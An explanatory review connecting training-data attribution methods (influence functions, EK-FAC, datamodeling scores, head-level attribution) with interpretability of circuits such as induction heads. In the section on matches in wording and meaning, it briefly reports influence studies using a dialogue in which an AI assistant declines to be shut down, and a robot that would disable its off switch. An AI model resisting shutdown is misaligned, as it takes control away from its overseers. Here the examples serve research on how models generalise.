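# Connecting training-data attribution with mechanistic and developmental interpretability

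## What do data attribution and interpretability each explain?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Training starts with random weights, the numbers that determine how the network computes. It adjusts them over billions of tokens to lower the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the text. Nobody writes the resulting program by hand, so researchers have to explain it afterwards. Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to something the trained model does or contains. Mechanistic interpretability identifies which internal parts produce a behaviour, and how. Developmental interpretability studies the training run to find out when those parts formed.

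Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes mechanistic interpretability as bottom-up because it starts from single units and small groups of them. Influence functions, a standard tool of data attribution, are top-down because they work back from a behaviour. Anthropic expected the two approaches to converge.

### One attention head, three questions

Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass along one vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. An attention head is a component of a layer that moves information between positions. For each token, it gives that token and each earlier one a weight, with the weights summing to one, and brings in information from the positions with high weight.

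The best-studied kind of attention head is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it raises the predicted probability of that token (copying). For example, if "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared in a text, then at the next "Mrs" the head attends to the earlier "Dursley" and makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" again. The definition uses random tokens because memorised word pairs can't help predict them.

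An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. Its attention has to depend on the token before the candidate position, but a single head computes attention only from the two positions themselves. The earlier head, called the previous-token head, therefore copies the preceding token into each position, and the induction head matches on that copy. The two heads form a circuit, a set of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads never form in one-layer transformers, which have no earlier layer to supply the copy.

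Researchers find induction heads in a large model with a prefix-matching score, which is the average attention from each token to the tokens that directly followed the same token in earlier repeats. Olsson and colleagues ran the model on 25 random tokens repeated four times, and Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used 50 tokens repeated four times. A score near 1 means that almost all of the head's attention goes to those following tokens. About 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, and some reached 0.98. The score measures only prefix matching, and Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that it identifies induction heads by their behaviour without verifying the underlying circuit. When they disabled the top-scoring 1% of heads, accuracy on a task of spotting repeated letters fell from 91.3% to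 59.7%, while disabling the same number of random heads left it at 85.9%.

Besides heads, researchers may want to explain features. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input, such as French text or a programming error. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated properties, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

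To learn when the heads formed, Olsson and colleagues applied the same score to checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. They used 200 checkpoints for each small model and 14 or 15 for each large one. The heads appeared abruptly, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, the models became much better at using context. The gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) and then stayed there. The loss curve also showed a visible bump. A period like this, in which a network acquires a particular structure or ability, is called a developmental stage.

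The timing does not show which texts were responsible. Apart from a few runs on a different dataset, Olsson and colleagues trained all their models on the same tokens in the same order, so comparing the models could not separate one document's contribution from another's. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) investigated which texts were responsible in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They criticize interpretability for remaining static, meaning that it can describe a circuit but not trace its causes in the training corpus. In Pythia, a family of small open models, they traced induction heads largely to repetitive text such as LaTeX and XML. When they retrained without the examples with the highest attribution scores, the heads formed late or weakly.

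### The influence function

Retraining a model once per training example would show how each example affects it, but would take an infeasible amount of compute. An influence function instead gives a first-order estimate of how a measured quantity would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. The idea comes from robust statistics. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) gives the derivation in the form that most later work follows.

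Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss of weights $\theta$ on example $z$, and $J(\theta)$ for the average loss over all $N$ training examples. Suppose that training finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise $J$. Now add a little extra weight $\epsilon$ to one example $z_m$, so that the best weights become

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; J(\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta).$$

At a minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes, one per weight) is zero:

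$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$, and setting $\epsilon = 0$, gives $H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*) = 0$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for the change in the weights, and applying the chain rule to any measured quantity $f(\theta)$, yields the influence of $z_m$ on $f$:

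$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

The rightmost term, the example's gradient, is the direction in weight space that increases the example's loss, and the minus sign reverses it. The inverse Hessian shrinks movement in sharply curved directions, where other examples constrain the weights, and allows more in flat ones. The gradient of $f$ then converts the weight change into a change in the measured quantity. Adding one extra copy of $z_m$ corresponds to $\epsilon = 1/N$, and deleting $z_m$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/N$.

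The meaning of an influence's sign depends on what $f$ measures. When $f$ is the loss on some test text, a negative influence means the example helps and a positive influence means it harms, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains. When $f$ is a score, such as the strength of an induction head, a positive influence means the example strengthens the head. Some papers define influence by removing an example instead of adding weight to it, which flips every sign.

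A model with a single weight shows the whole calculation. Fit a mean $\theta$ to the data 1, 2 and 6, with half the squared error as the loss. The optimum is 3 and the Hessian is 1. At the optimum, the gradient of the loss on the point 6 is $3 - 6 = -3$, so its influence on the fitted mean is $+3$ per unit of $\epsilon$. With three data points, one extra copy means $\epsilon = 1/3$, and the influence per copy is $+1$. (For the loss on a test point at 5, the same extra copy has influence $-2$, so it helps. For a test point at 1 the figure is $+2$, and it harms.)

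The estimate therefore predicts that doubling the weight of the 6 will move the mean from 3 to 4, and that deleting it will move the mean to 2. Refitting gives 3.75 and 1.5. The exact mean is $3 + 3\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$, but the influence function gives $3 + 3\epsilon$ because it uses the curvature from before the data changed. A Newton step recomputes the Hessian after the change, and it is exact in both cases because the loss is quadratic. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) examines the gap between the two estimates and quotes an earlier result that influence underestimates the Newton step, up to terms that shrink as regularisation grows. When the 6 is deleted, for example, the influence function predicts a shift of 1, while the Newton step gives the true shift of 1.5.

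Neural networks violate a more basic assumption, that the training loss has a single well-defined minimum. They have more weights than the data can determine, so the loss is flat in some directions, the Hessian has eigenvalues at or near zero, and its inverse becomes very large or does not exist. The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before inverting. In the three-point example, a damping of 1 would halve the influence of the 6, from $+1$ to $+0.5$. In a network, damping shrinks the contribution of the flattest directions the most. Researchers have considerable freedom in choosing $\lambda$. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), for example, sets it to a fraction of the largest eigenvalue in absolute size. Damping also changes what the influence estimate means. Grosse and colleagues explain that the damped estimate approximates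 what would happen if training put more weight on one example while a penalty held the network's weights and outputs near their current values. This makes sense for a network whose training stopped short of any minimum, but it is a more local question than what would happen if the model had never seen the text, and they expect the estimate to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits.

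Size is the other obstacle, and EK-FAC is the approximation that made influence functions affordable for large models. A layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million weights, and its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC first replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights and never has negative eigenvalues. It then ignores curvature between layers, leaving one block per layer. Within a block, the gradient of the weights is the product of the layer's input activations and the gradients at its outputs. If these two are statistically independent, the block splits into two small matrices, one for inputs and one for outputs, with a million entries each in this example. That much is the older method K-FAC. EK-FAC keeps its eigenvectors and refits the eigenvalues to the gradient variance measured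 along each of them. Grosse and colleagues used it on models of up to 52 billion parameters and found accuracy similar to that of much slower iterative solvers. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested the approximations one by one on small networks trained to read handwritten digits. Better curvature consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues accounted for most of the error, which is the part that EK-FAC repairs. (The Bayesian influence function avoids the Hessian altogether, replacing it with a covariance over sampled weights.)

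### Checking the estimates by retraining

An influence score relies on so many approximations that it is only a hypothesis. A retraining test trains the model again with chosen examples removed, repeated or reweighted to check whether the predicted change occurs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls retraining the gold standard. The purest version removes one example at a time, but it takes a lot of compute and is often uninformative, because the effect of a single example can be smaller than the difference between two runs with different random seeds.

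The common substitute is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which *TRAK* (2023) introduced. The name comes from datamodels, which *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as linear models that predict a network's output from which examples were in its training set. To compute the LDS, researchers draw many random subsets of the data, all of the same size. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples to get a prediction. They then train a model on the subset, preferably several times with different seeds, and record the average outcome. The LDS is the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes across the subsets, averaged over the test queries.

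The three-point example has only three subsets of size two, each made by leaving one point out:

| Point left out | Predicted mean | Refitted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.5 |

The LDS is a perfect 1 because the order is right in every row, even though the amounts are all wrong. A high score therefore shows that a method ranks datasets correctly, which is enough for choosing data but not for forecasting the size of an effect. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that the LDS also tests only sums of individual scores. Such sums can't describe the effect of two near-identical documents when losing either one changes nothing but losing both removes an ability.

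A low score can also be ambiguous, because it may reflect seed noise rather than a poor method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that this noise pulls the measured correlation towards zero however many subsets one draws. If $r$ is the ratio of seed variance to variance due to the data, and $R$ is the number of runs per subset, the noise divides a Pearson correlation by $\sqrt{1 + r/R}$. For a small image classifier the median $r$ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.77 with the usual five runs and 0.48 with one. For two language tasks $r$ was below 0.4, and noise lowered the five-run score by a few per cent. Estimating the noise from the spread between seeds and correcting for it reproduced the five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. The LDS typically takes hundreds or even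 thousands of training runs, according to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), and even with this saving it remains out of reach for large language models. Most claims about heads and circuits rest instead on a handful of targeted retrainings.

### Three ways to join the fields

Interpretability can enter the influence formula in three places. One is the measured quantity $f$. The derivation holds for any differentiable function of the weights, not only the loss on a test text, so $f$ can be an attention head's score on repeated random tokens or the activation of an SAE feature. The formula then ranks training examples by their effect on a part of the network.

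Another is the set of weights that count. Because EK-FAC treats each layer separately, the total influence is a sum of one term per layer, and a researcher can read off the terms or keep only some. Chen and colleagues combine this restriction with a new $f$: they measure a head's function with a probe, and compute both gradients and the Hessian only over that head's own weights $\theta_{\text{sub}}$:

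$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z)^\top\, \hat H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}.$$

The two changes are independent, and the restriction can miss part of an example's influence. An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so an example that strengthens the earlier head will also help the induction circuit. Attribution that counts only the later head's weights leaves out that effect.

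The remaining option is to repeat the measurement at many checkpoints, which gives each example a curve over training instead of a single score. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* does this and compares the curves with leave-one-out retraining, which measures how the loss on one example differs throughout training when another example is left out. A text can matter at one developmental stage and be irrelevant at the next, and a score computed only from the final weights would miss this change. However, the assumption that the weights are at a loss minimum is least justified here, because they are still changing quickly in the middle of a stage.

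### The argument for joining them

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that behavioural tests alone cannot give assurance about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want, in new situations. The reason is that training underspecifies the network. Many different settings of the weights reach the same low training loss, and some of them solve the task in qualitatively different ways. Two such networks agree on the training data but may behave differently on new inputs. The paper attributes this difference to their internal algorithms and representations.

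They then observe that most alignment techniques, from fine-tuning on selected examples to learning from human preferences, work by changing the model's training data. Developers choose data that they hope will produce a certain behaviour, but they don't examine the internal structure that connects the data to the behaviour.

It might seem that enough good data would remove the problem, by making the intended behaviour the unique best solution. The paper answers with a result from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Compare a simple solution $u$ with a more accurate but more complex one $v$, and measure complexity by the local learning coefficient $\lambda$, which is lower for simpler solutions. After $n$ samples, a Bayesian learner with average loss $\ell$ prefers the simple, less accurate solution as long as

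$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\lambda(v)-\lambda(u)}{\ell(u)-\ell(v)}.$$

For example, if the complexity gap is 10 and the loss gap is 0.01, Bayesian inference favours the simpler solution up to a sample size of about 9,100. It can therefore favour a shortcut that complies with the specification most of the time over the intended behaviour, even when unlimited data would single out the intended behaviour. The theorem concerns Bayesian inference, whereas ordinary training uses gradient descent, which is a different procedure. The paper acknowledges this difference and presents the result as a proof of concept.

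They therefore propose a programme with two parts: interpretability, or "learning to read" the structure inside a model, and patterning, or "learning to write" it by designing the data. One objection is that trial and error has worked well so far. They reply that steam engines also began as tinkering, until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary. Another objection is that the relation between data and structure is too complicated to understand. They point to the interpretable features found in large models with SAEs, but concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may still be out of reach.

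The claim that attribution and interpretability explain different things is stronger than the case for combining them. If models with the same loss can use different algorithms, then a list of influential training examples doesn't identify which algorithm a model learned, and a circuit diagram doesn't show how the data would have to change for the model to learn another. Experiments are needed to determine whether current tools are accurate enough to be worth combining.

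## In which layers does a training example act?

The EK-FAC approximation ignores curvature between layers. This loses information, but it also lets researchers divide an example's influence among the layers. Write $G_\ell$ for the curvature of layer $\ell$, $\lambda_\ell$ for its damping and $\nabla_\ell$ for the gradient with respect to that layer's weights. Inverting the whole curvature matrix then amounts to inverting each layer's block separately, and the influence of example $z$ on a measured quantity $f$ becomes a sum of one term per layer:

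$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) \approx \sum_{\ell} -\,\nabla_\ell f^\top (G_\ell + \lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\, \nabla_\ell L(z).$$

Take a network with two layers of one weight each, and let $f$ be the loss on a query, meaning the text whose prediction a researcher wants to explain. Suppose that the query gradient is $(2, 1)$, the training gradient is $(1, -3)$, the curvatures are 2 and 1, and there is no damping. The layer terms are

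$$-\frac{2 \cdot 1}{2} = -1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{1 \cdot (-3)}{1} = +3.$$

The total is $+2$. Since $f$ is a loss, the example harms the query overall. A single influence score would not show that the example helps in the first layer.

The balance between layers depends partly on the damping. With a damping of 1 in both layers, the terms would be $-0.67$ and $+1.5$. Grosse and colleagues, who introduced this decomposition for large language models, set each layer's damping to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue.

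### Influence by layer in large models

They studied four pretrained transformers with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They measured influence on the log-probability of a completion given a prompt, so a positive influence in their results means that a training text makes the completion more likely. They counted only the weights of the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer layer that process each token's vector separately, and treated the attention weights and embeddings as fixed. They chose the MLPs because MLPs hold most of a transformer's weights and earlier work had located factual knowledge there.

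The gradient of a training text is a sum over its tokens, so each layer term splits into one term per token. This gives a grid of layers by tokens, which can show that most of the influence comes from a single phrase. But the gradient at one token also depends on activations that carry information from earlier tokens and on error signals from later ones. If attention heads gather a sentence's information at a full stop, the grid may assign the sentence's influence to the full stop. Grosse and colleagues also learned little from the sign of individual tokens' influence.

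In the 52-billion-parameter model, influence was spread almost evenly across the layers on average, based on 50 random queries and the 500 most influential texts for each. Individual queries looked quite different. For memorised quotations, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, and simple factual completions, influence was mostly in the upper layers. For arithmetic word problems, code and translation into Mandarin, it was mostly in the middle layers. When the model played the role of an AI discussing its own goals, influence was also mostly in the middle layers, with some at both ends. The smallest model showed roughly the same patterns, but less consistently.

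They then ranked texts by the influence of one third of the layers at a time. For the query "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", the top text for the upper third was about retail inflation in India, and the top text for the lower third reported a month's American inflation figures. Both contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top text for the middle third discussed the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence without using the phrase. For a query about superintelligent AI, a passage on business organisations that happened to share the words "survive and thrive" ranked highly for the upper layers. An argument that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have reason to disable its off switch ranked highly for the middle layers.

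These examples illustrate the pattern, but they are single texts for two queries. The ranking also covered only the 10,000 texts with the highest total influence, so it could have missed a text with a strong effect in one third of the layers and an opposite effect elsewhere.

### Matches in wording and matches in meaning

Model size affected the kind of match even more visibly than layer did. When the query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant declines to be shut down, the most influential texts for the 810-million-parameter model shared fragments such as "continue existing" with it but were otherwise mostly unrelated to it. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay and a story about a man close to death in a desert. A word problem about selling hair clips gave a similar result. The small model's top text, excluding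 a few that merely repeated words such as "add", was about a legal dispute over elevator clips, while a leading text for the large model contained a worked calculation of an average.

Translation gives a cleaner test because it removes nearly all the shared wording. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for each of two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and measured the influence of the same English texts again. This influence was close to zero in the smallest model and grew with model size. The experiment compared model sizes, not layers, so it doesn't show whether the cross-lingual influence is concentrated in the middle layers, where the translation query drew most of its influence.

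Even the large models generalised less than these examples suggest. Influence fell almost to zero when a training text mentioned the completion before the prompt. For example, a text that names George Washington before mentioning the first president has little influence on a query with the first president in the prompt and George Washington in the completion.

None of this establishes that the influential texts taught the model what the query tests. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Under the Influence* by training small GPT-2-style models on a full corpus, and on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical construction or supported a chosen fact. For the queries that only the full model got right, they counted how many of the ten training sentences that each attribution method ranked highest contained the construction or supported the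 fact. The best method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars". It reached only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although a keyword search found them every time.

Many of the other sentences were relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model with "the boy hurt himself". For facts, the matches were weaker. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects (Paris but not France, for example), and 19% mentioned both. This is partly because scaling every gradient to the same length favours very short sentences. When a retrieved sentence contained the right construction, it usually also contained the same word as the query. For reflexives, fewer than 3% of these matches used a different form. Grosse and colleagues saw similar wording-level matches in their smallest model. Sindlinger and colleagues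 did not split influence by layer, so the claim about abstract middle layers still lacks a retraining test of this kind.

### The dispute over which layers to use

Calculating influence over all layers is expensive, and researchers have often used the last layer alone. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argued that this is close to the worst choice. Late layers compute features that many examples share, so many examples push on the same weights. If their pushes oppose each other, the weights hardly move, yet every example gets a large influence score. They measured this cancellation by dividing the total size of the individual pushes on a set of weights $W$ by the distance the weights actually moved:

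$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_c \eta_c \sum_i \lVert \nabla_W L(z_i)\rVert}{\sum_c \lVert W_{c+1} - W_c\rVert},$$

where $c$ runs over checkpoints and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate. In a small convolutional network that classified news stories, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last.

For each layer, they then deleted the training examples that scored as most helpful to a test prediction, and retrained the model. The scores came from TracIn, which multiplies the two gradients directly, without a Hessian, and sums over checkpoints. Deleting by first-layer scores lowered the model's output for the correct class by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.016 for last-layer scores. The drop was 0.075 for the second layer and 0.065 for all layers together. The gap between the earliest and last layers was wider in BERT, a transformer they fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, where the drop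 was 0.100 for the word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the network's input) and 0.013 for the last layer.

The gradient for a word embedding carries information about the word's context because it passes back through every layer above. The gradients for "not" in "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read" had a similarity of 0.34. The similarity was $-0.05$ between "I do not like him" and a sentence with "not only ... but". Scores computed from the embeddings can therefore be informative about a distinction that the layers above them compute.

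Yeh and colleagues warned that their finding about the last layer may not extend to models that generate text, and their transformer experiments compared only the two ends of the network. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested the layers between. They added wrong labels to eight language-understanding datasets, fine-tuned four models, removed the 30% of examples with the worst influence scores, and fine-tuned again, with ten random seeds per setting. Besides TracIn, they used two related methods: Cosine, which uses only the direction of the gradients, and DataInf, which adds a curvature correction that takes little compute.

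| Model | Attention layers | Layers with the best scores | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | 18–23 | DataInf |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16 | 4–7, level with random removal | DataInf |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 28 | 7–13 (0–6 also tied for DataInf) | Cosine, DataInf |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 8–15 | DataInf |

Early and middle layers did well in the two larger models with a usable signal, late ones in RoBERTa, and none in Llama beat deleting examples at random. The cancellation ratio barely predicted accuracy after retraining, with rank correlations between $-0.3$ and $0.3$ when the ordinary averaged scores did the filtering. Vitel and Chhabra also proved that adding weights with high cancellation can, for some test point, separate a mislabelled example from a clean one more clearly. (This is an existence result, so it refutes a general rule against such weights without saying how often they help.)

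The last layer's poor reputation depended on how the scores were combined. Averaging lets a few large values dominate and opposite values cancel. An alternative is voting, in which each layer and each validation example casts votes against the training examples it scored worst. Under voting, TracIn scores from Mistral's final classification layer rose from twelfth place to joint first, and those from RoBERTa's rose from tenth to second.

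The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Yeh and colleagues looked for the examples behind one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra looked for bad labels that lower accuracy across a whole dataset. The later results rule out a general preference for the first layer, but give no better support to one for the middle layers. Vitel and Chhabra report that their findings also held on text-generation datasets. However, both studies looked for influential examples in a task's own training data, so they provide little evidence about which layers to use when searching for the pretraining texts behind a long generated answer.

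### Does concentrated influence locate the mechanism?

It would be convenient if a layer with most of the influence also contained the mechanism that produces the behaviour. The decomposition itself gives a reason for doubt, because it relies on layers not interacting. Return to the two-layer case and suppose that the curvature matrix also has an entry of 1 linking the layers:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad -H^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

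The influence is now $2 \cdot (-4) + 1 \cdot 7 = -1$, so the example that harmed the query now helps it. We can still assign $-8$ to the first layer and $+7$ to the second, but each number now depends on the training gradients in both layers.

Hong and colleagues give the general form of the missing entries. For layers $i$ and $j$,

$$G_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k} J_i(x_k)^\top H_k^{(u)} J_j(x_k),$$

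where $J_i$ records how the outputs respond to the weights of layer $i$, and $H_k^{(u)}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. The entry is large when changes in the two layers move the outputs in similar ways, which is to say when one layer could partly do the other's work.

One study measured how much each simplification between the exact Hessian and K-FAC reduced accuracy in small digit classifiers, using the linear datamodeling score. For networks of depth eight, dropping the links between layers accounted for 13% of the total drop in accuracy after 10 epochs (passes through the data) and 47% after 1,000, although the total gap between methods was smaller by then. Interaction between layers grew strongly with depth, but the share of the drop that came from ignoring it followed a less regular pattern. That share was 9% in the narrowest network of depth one and 26% at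 depth eight, but over 40% in two wider networks of depth one. There is some theoretical reason to expect weaker interactions in language models, because in networks with one hidden layer the links shrink, relative to the blocks they connect, as the number of possible outputs grows. It is unknown whether this holds for deep transformers.

Leaving out attention causes a more definite gap. An induction head does its matching with attention weights, and the sum that Grosse and colleagues calculated has no term for them. A repetitive text that helped to build such a head would get credit only for its effect on the MLPs. They acknowledged that they probably missed influence of this kind. "Spread evenly through the network" therefore means spread evenly through its MLPs. (Calculating influence over a single head's weights addresses this directly.)

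Even with an exact calculation over all the weights, the places where a behaviour can change would still differ from the places where the network produces it. A layer's term is the query's sensitivity to that layer's weights multiplied by the change the training example causes in them. In the original two-layer case, the query was twice as sensitive to the first layer, but the second layer had the larger term. If the training gradient in the first layer had been zero, that layer's term would have been zero, however much the query relied on the layer.

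Work on editing facts shows that these two locations can be far apart. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Causal tracing first adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer predicts the answer. It then restores the original activations at one place in the network and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. For each fact, they compared the recovered probability with the success of ROME, an editing method that rewrites one MLP matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer.

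If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, editing success should be higher at layers where tracing finds a larger effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the two was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Edits scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success and for editing methods that worked less uniformly. Across five versions of the editing task, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variance. It explained the most when the edit forced the model to give the right answer to the same noisy prompt that tracing uses.

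Hase and colleagues suggest that a given fact could be stored in many layers and happens to be stored in some of them. They conclude that tracing answers a different question from editing, not that tracing is wrong. For simple facts, the methods point to different layers. Tracing has its largest average effects in early to middle layers, edits succeed in almost any layer, and Grosse and colleagues found influence concentrated near the top of the network. The studies used different models and facts, so these results do not strictly contradict each other, but they give no reason to treat any of the three methods as a substitute for the others.

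A successful edit is weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best edit at each place they tested in a language model and found that edits at random places could work as well as aligning the full model. The same caution applies to locating an example's influence in a particular layer. A more direct test would be to retrain with the example's gradient blocked in that layer and check whether the predicted part of its effect disappears. The next step would be to disable parts of the layer and check whether the behaviour depends on them.

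## Which training examples build a particular attention head?

Grosse and colleagues left out the attention weights when they divided influence among layers, so their results could not show whether a text helped build an attention head. Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA), which Chen and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, measures influence only on the weights of one chosen head. It ranks training texts by how much they strengthen that head's function.

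### How the method works

The first step is to find a head and the window of training in which it forms, using a metric that tracks how well each head performs a function at each checkpoint. For induction heads this is the prefix-matching score, which Chen and colleagues averaged over 100 strings of 8 to 20 random tokens, each written twice in a row. For previous-token heads it is the average attention to the token before the current one. The window for an induction head opens when its score rises above the early noise level of about 0.1 and closes when it reaches 0.4 to 0.5. Scoring every text in the training run for its effect on the head would have taken too much compute, so Chen and colleagues scored only the texts inside the window. They scored all of these in case a few rare ones were decisive. Public checkpoints are usually too far apart to capture such a quick change, so they retrained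 the four smallest Pythia models from scratch and saved the weights more often.

The second step isolates the head's four weight matrices. The query and key matrices ($W_Q$ and $W_K$) determine which positions the head attends to. The value and output matrices ($W_V$ and $W_O$) determine what it takes from those positions and what it adds to the model's activations. An induction head needs all four. For a previous-token head, whose function here is just to attend to the right position, MDA keeps only the query and key matrices.

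The third step replaces the loss on a query text with a probe, a differentiable measure of the head's function. The probe for a previous-token head is again its attention to the preceding token. The probe for an induction head measures more than attention. In the random string *a b c a b c*, the token to copy at the second *a* is *b*. The head's output at that position is a vector $r_t$. Its dot product with $u_b$, the vector that the model uses to score *b* as the next token, is the amount by which the head directly raises that score (the logit). The probe adds up these contributions over all positions with something to copy and averages over $M$ strings:

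$$f_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\big\langle r_t^{(s)},\, u_{y_t}\big\rangle,$$

where $y_t$ is the token to copy at position $t$ of string $s$.

The last step puts the probe into the influence formula, restricted to the head's own weights. For an induction head this gives a sum over three blocks of weights, each with its own EK-FAC curvature:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{MDA}}(z) = -\sum_{B \in \{QK,\,V,\,O\}} \nabla_B L(z)^\top\, \hat H_B^{-1}\, \nabla_B f_{\text{ind}}.$$

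The query and key matrices share a block because attention depends on their product, so changing one alters the effect of changing the other. MDA ignores curvature between the three blocks.

The gradients suggest which texts should score highly. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified head that only has to attend from position $t$ to the correct earlier position $j^*$. Write $x_j$ for the vector that enters the head at position $j$, $\alpha_{tj}$ for the attention from $t$ to $j$, and $d_k$ for the length of the query vectors. Then

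$$\nabla_{W_Q} \log \alpha_{tj^*} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\, W_K\Big(x_{j^*} - \sum_j \alpha_{tj}\,x_j\Big)\,x_t^\top.$$

The bracketed term is the vector at the correct position minus the average of everything the head currently attends to. The gradient pairs this difference with the current token. A training text scores highly when its loss gradient contains similar pairings, as it often does when tokens in the text repeat and are followed by the same tokens each time. The bracketed term shrinks to zero as the head puts all its attention on the correct position, so this calculation would measure little in a mature head.

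### Deleting and repeating the top texts

Inside the window the weights are far from a loss minimum, so the retraining tests matter more than the derivation. Chen and colleagues retrained each model through the window with the original settings and data order. They set the gradients of the top-ranked texts to zero in the deletion runs and inserted extra copies of those texts at a fixed step in the duplication runs. In the control runs, they deleted or inserted the same number of random texts.

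| Model | Window for the induction head (training steps) | Texts scored | Deleted | Repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 1,000–1,999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-31M | 0–1,199 | 1,228,800 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Pythia-70M | 0–999 | 1,024,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pythia-160M | 0–799 | 819,200 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

They say these interventions cover at most 10% of the texts, which is true of every run in the table except the last duplication run (12%).

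Deletion delayed or weakened the heads, and duplication made them form sooner. Random deletions had almost no effect, and random insertions did not speed up formation in the same way. This held for both induction heads and previous-token heads. In the 70M and 160M models, the induction score dipped shortly after the insertion before rising, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign of faster formation.

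In most cases, though, the runs ended at similar scores. A model trained without the top tenth of the texts still formed the head, but later. Even when Chen and colleagues masked a random 95% of the texts in the window, the induction score rose noticeably. They argue that copying from context lowers the loss on so many kinds of text that almost any sample of the corpus pushes the weights towards an induction head. They call the deleted texts necessary for the circuit to develop, but the similar final scores support a weaker claim, that the texts are necessary for it to develop at the usual time. In a summary for general readers, they describe the result as control over how quickly circuits emerge.

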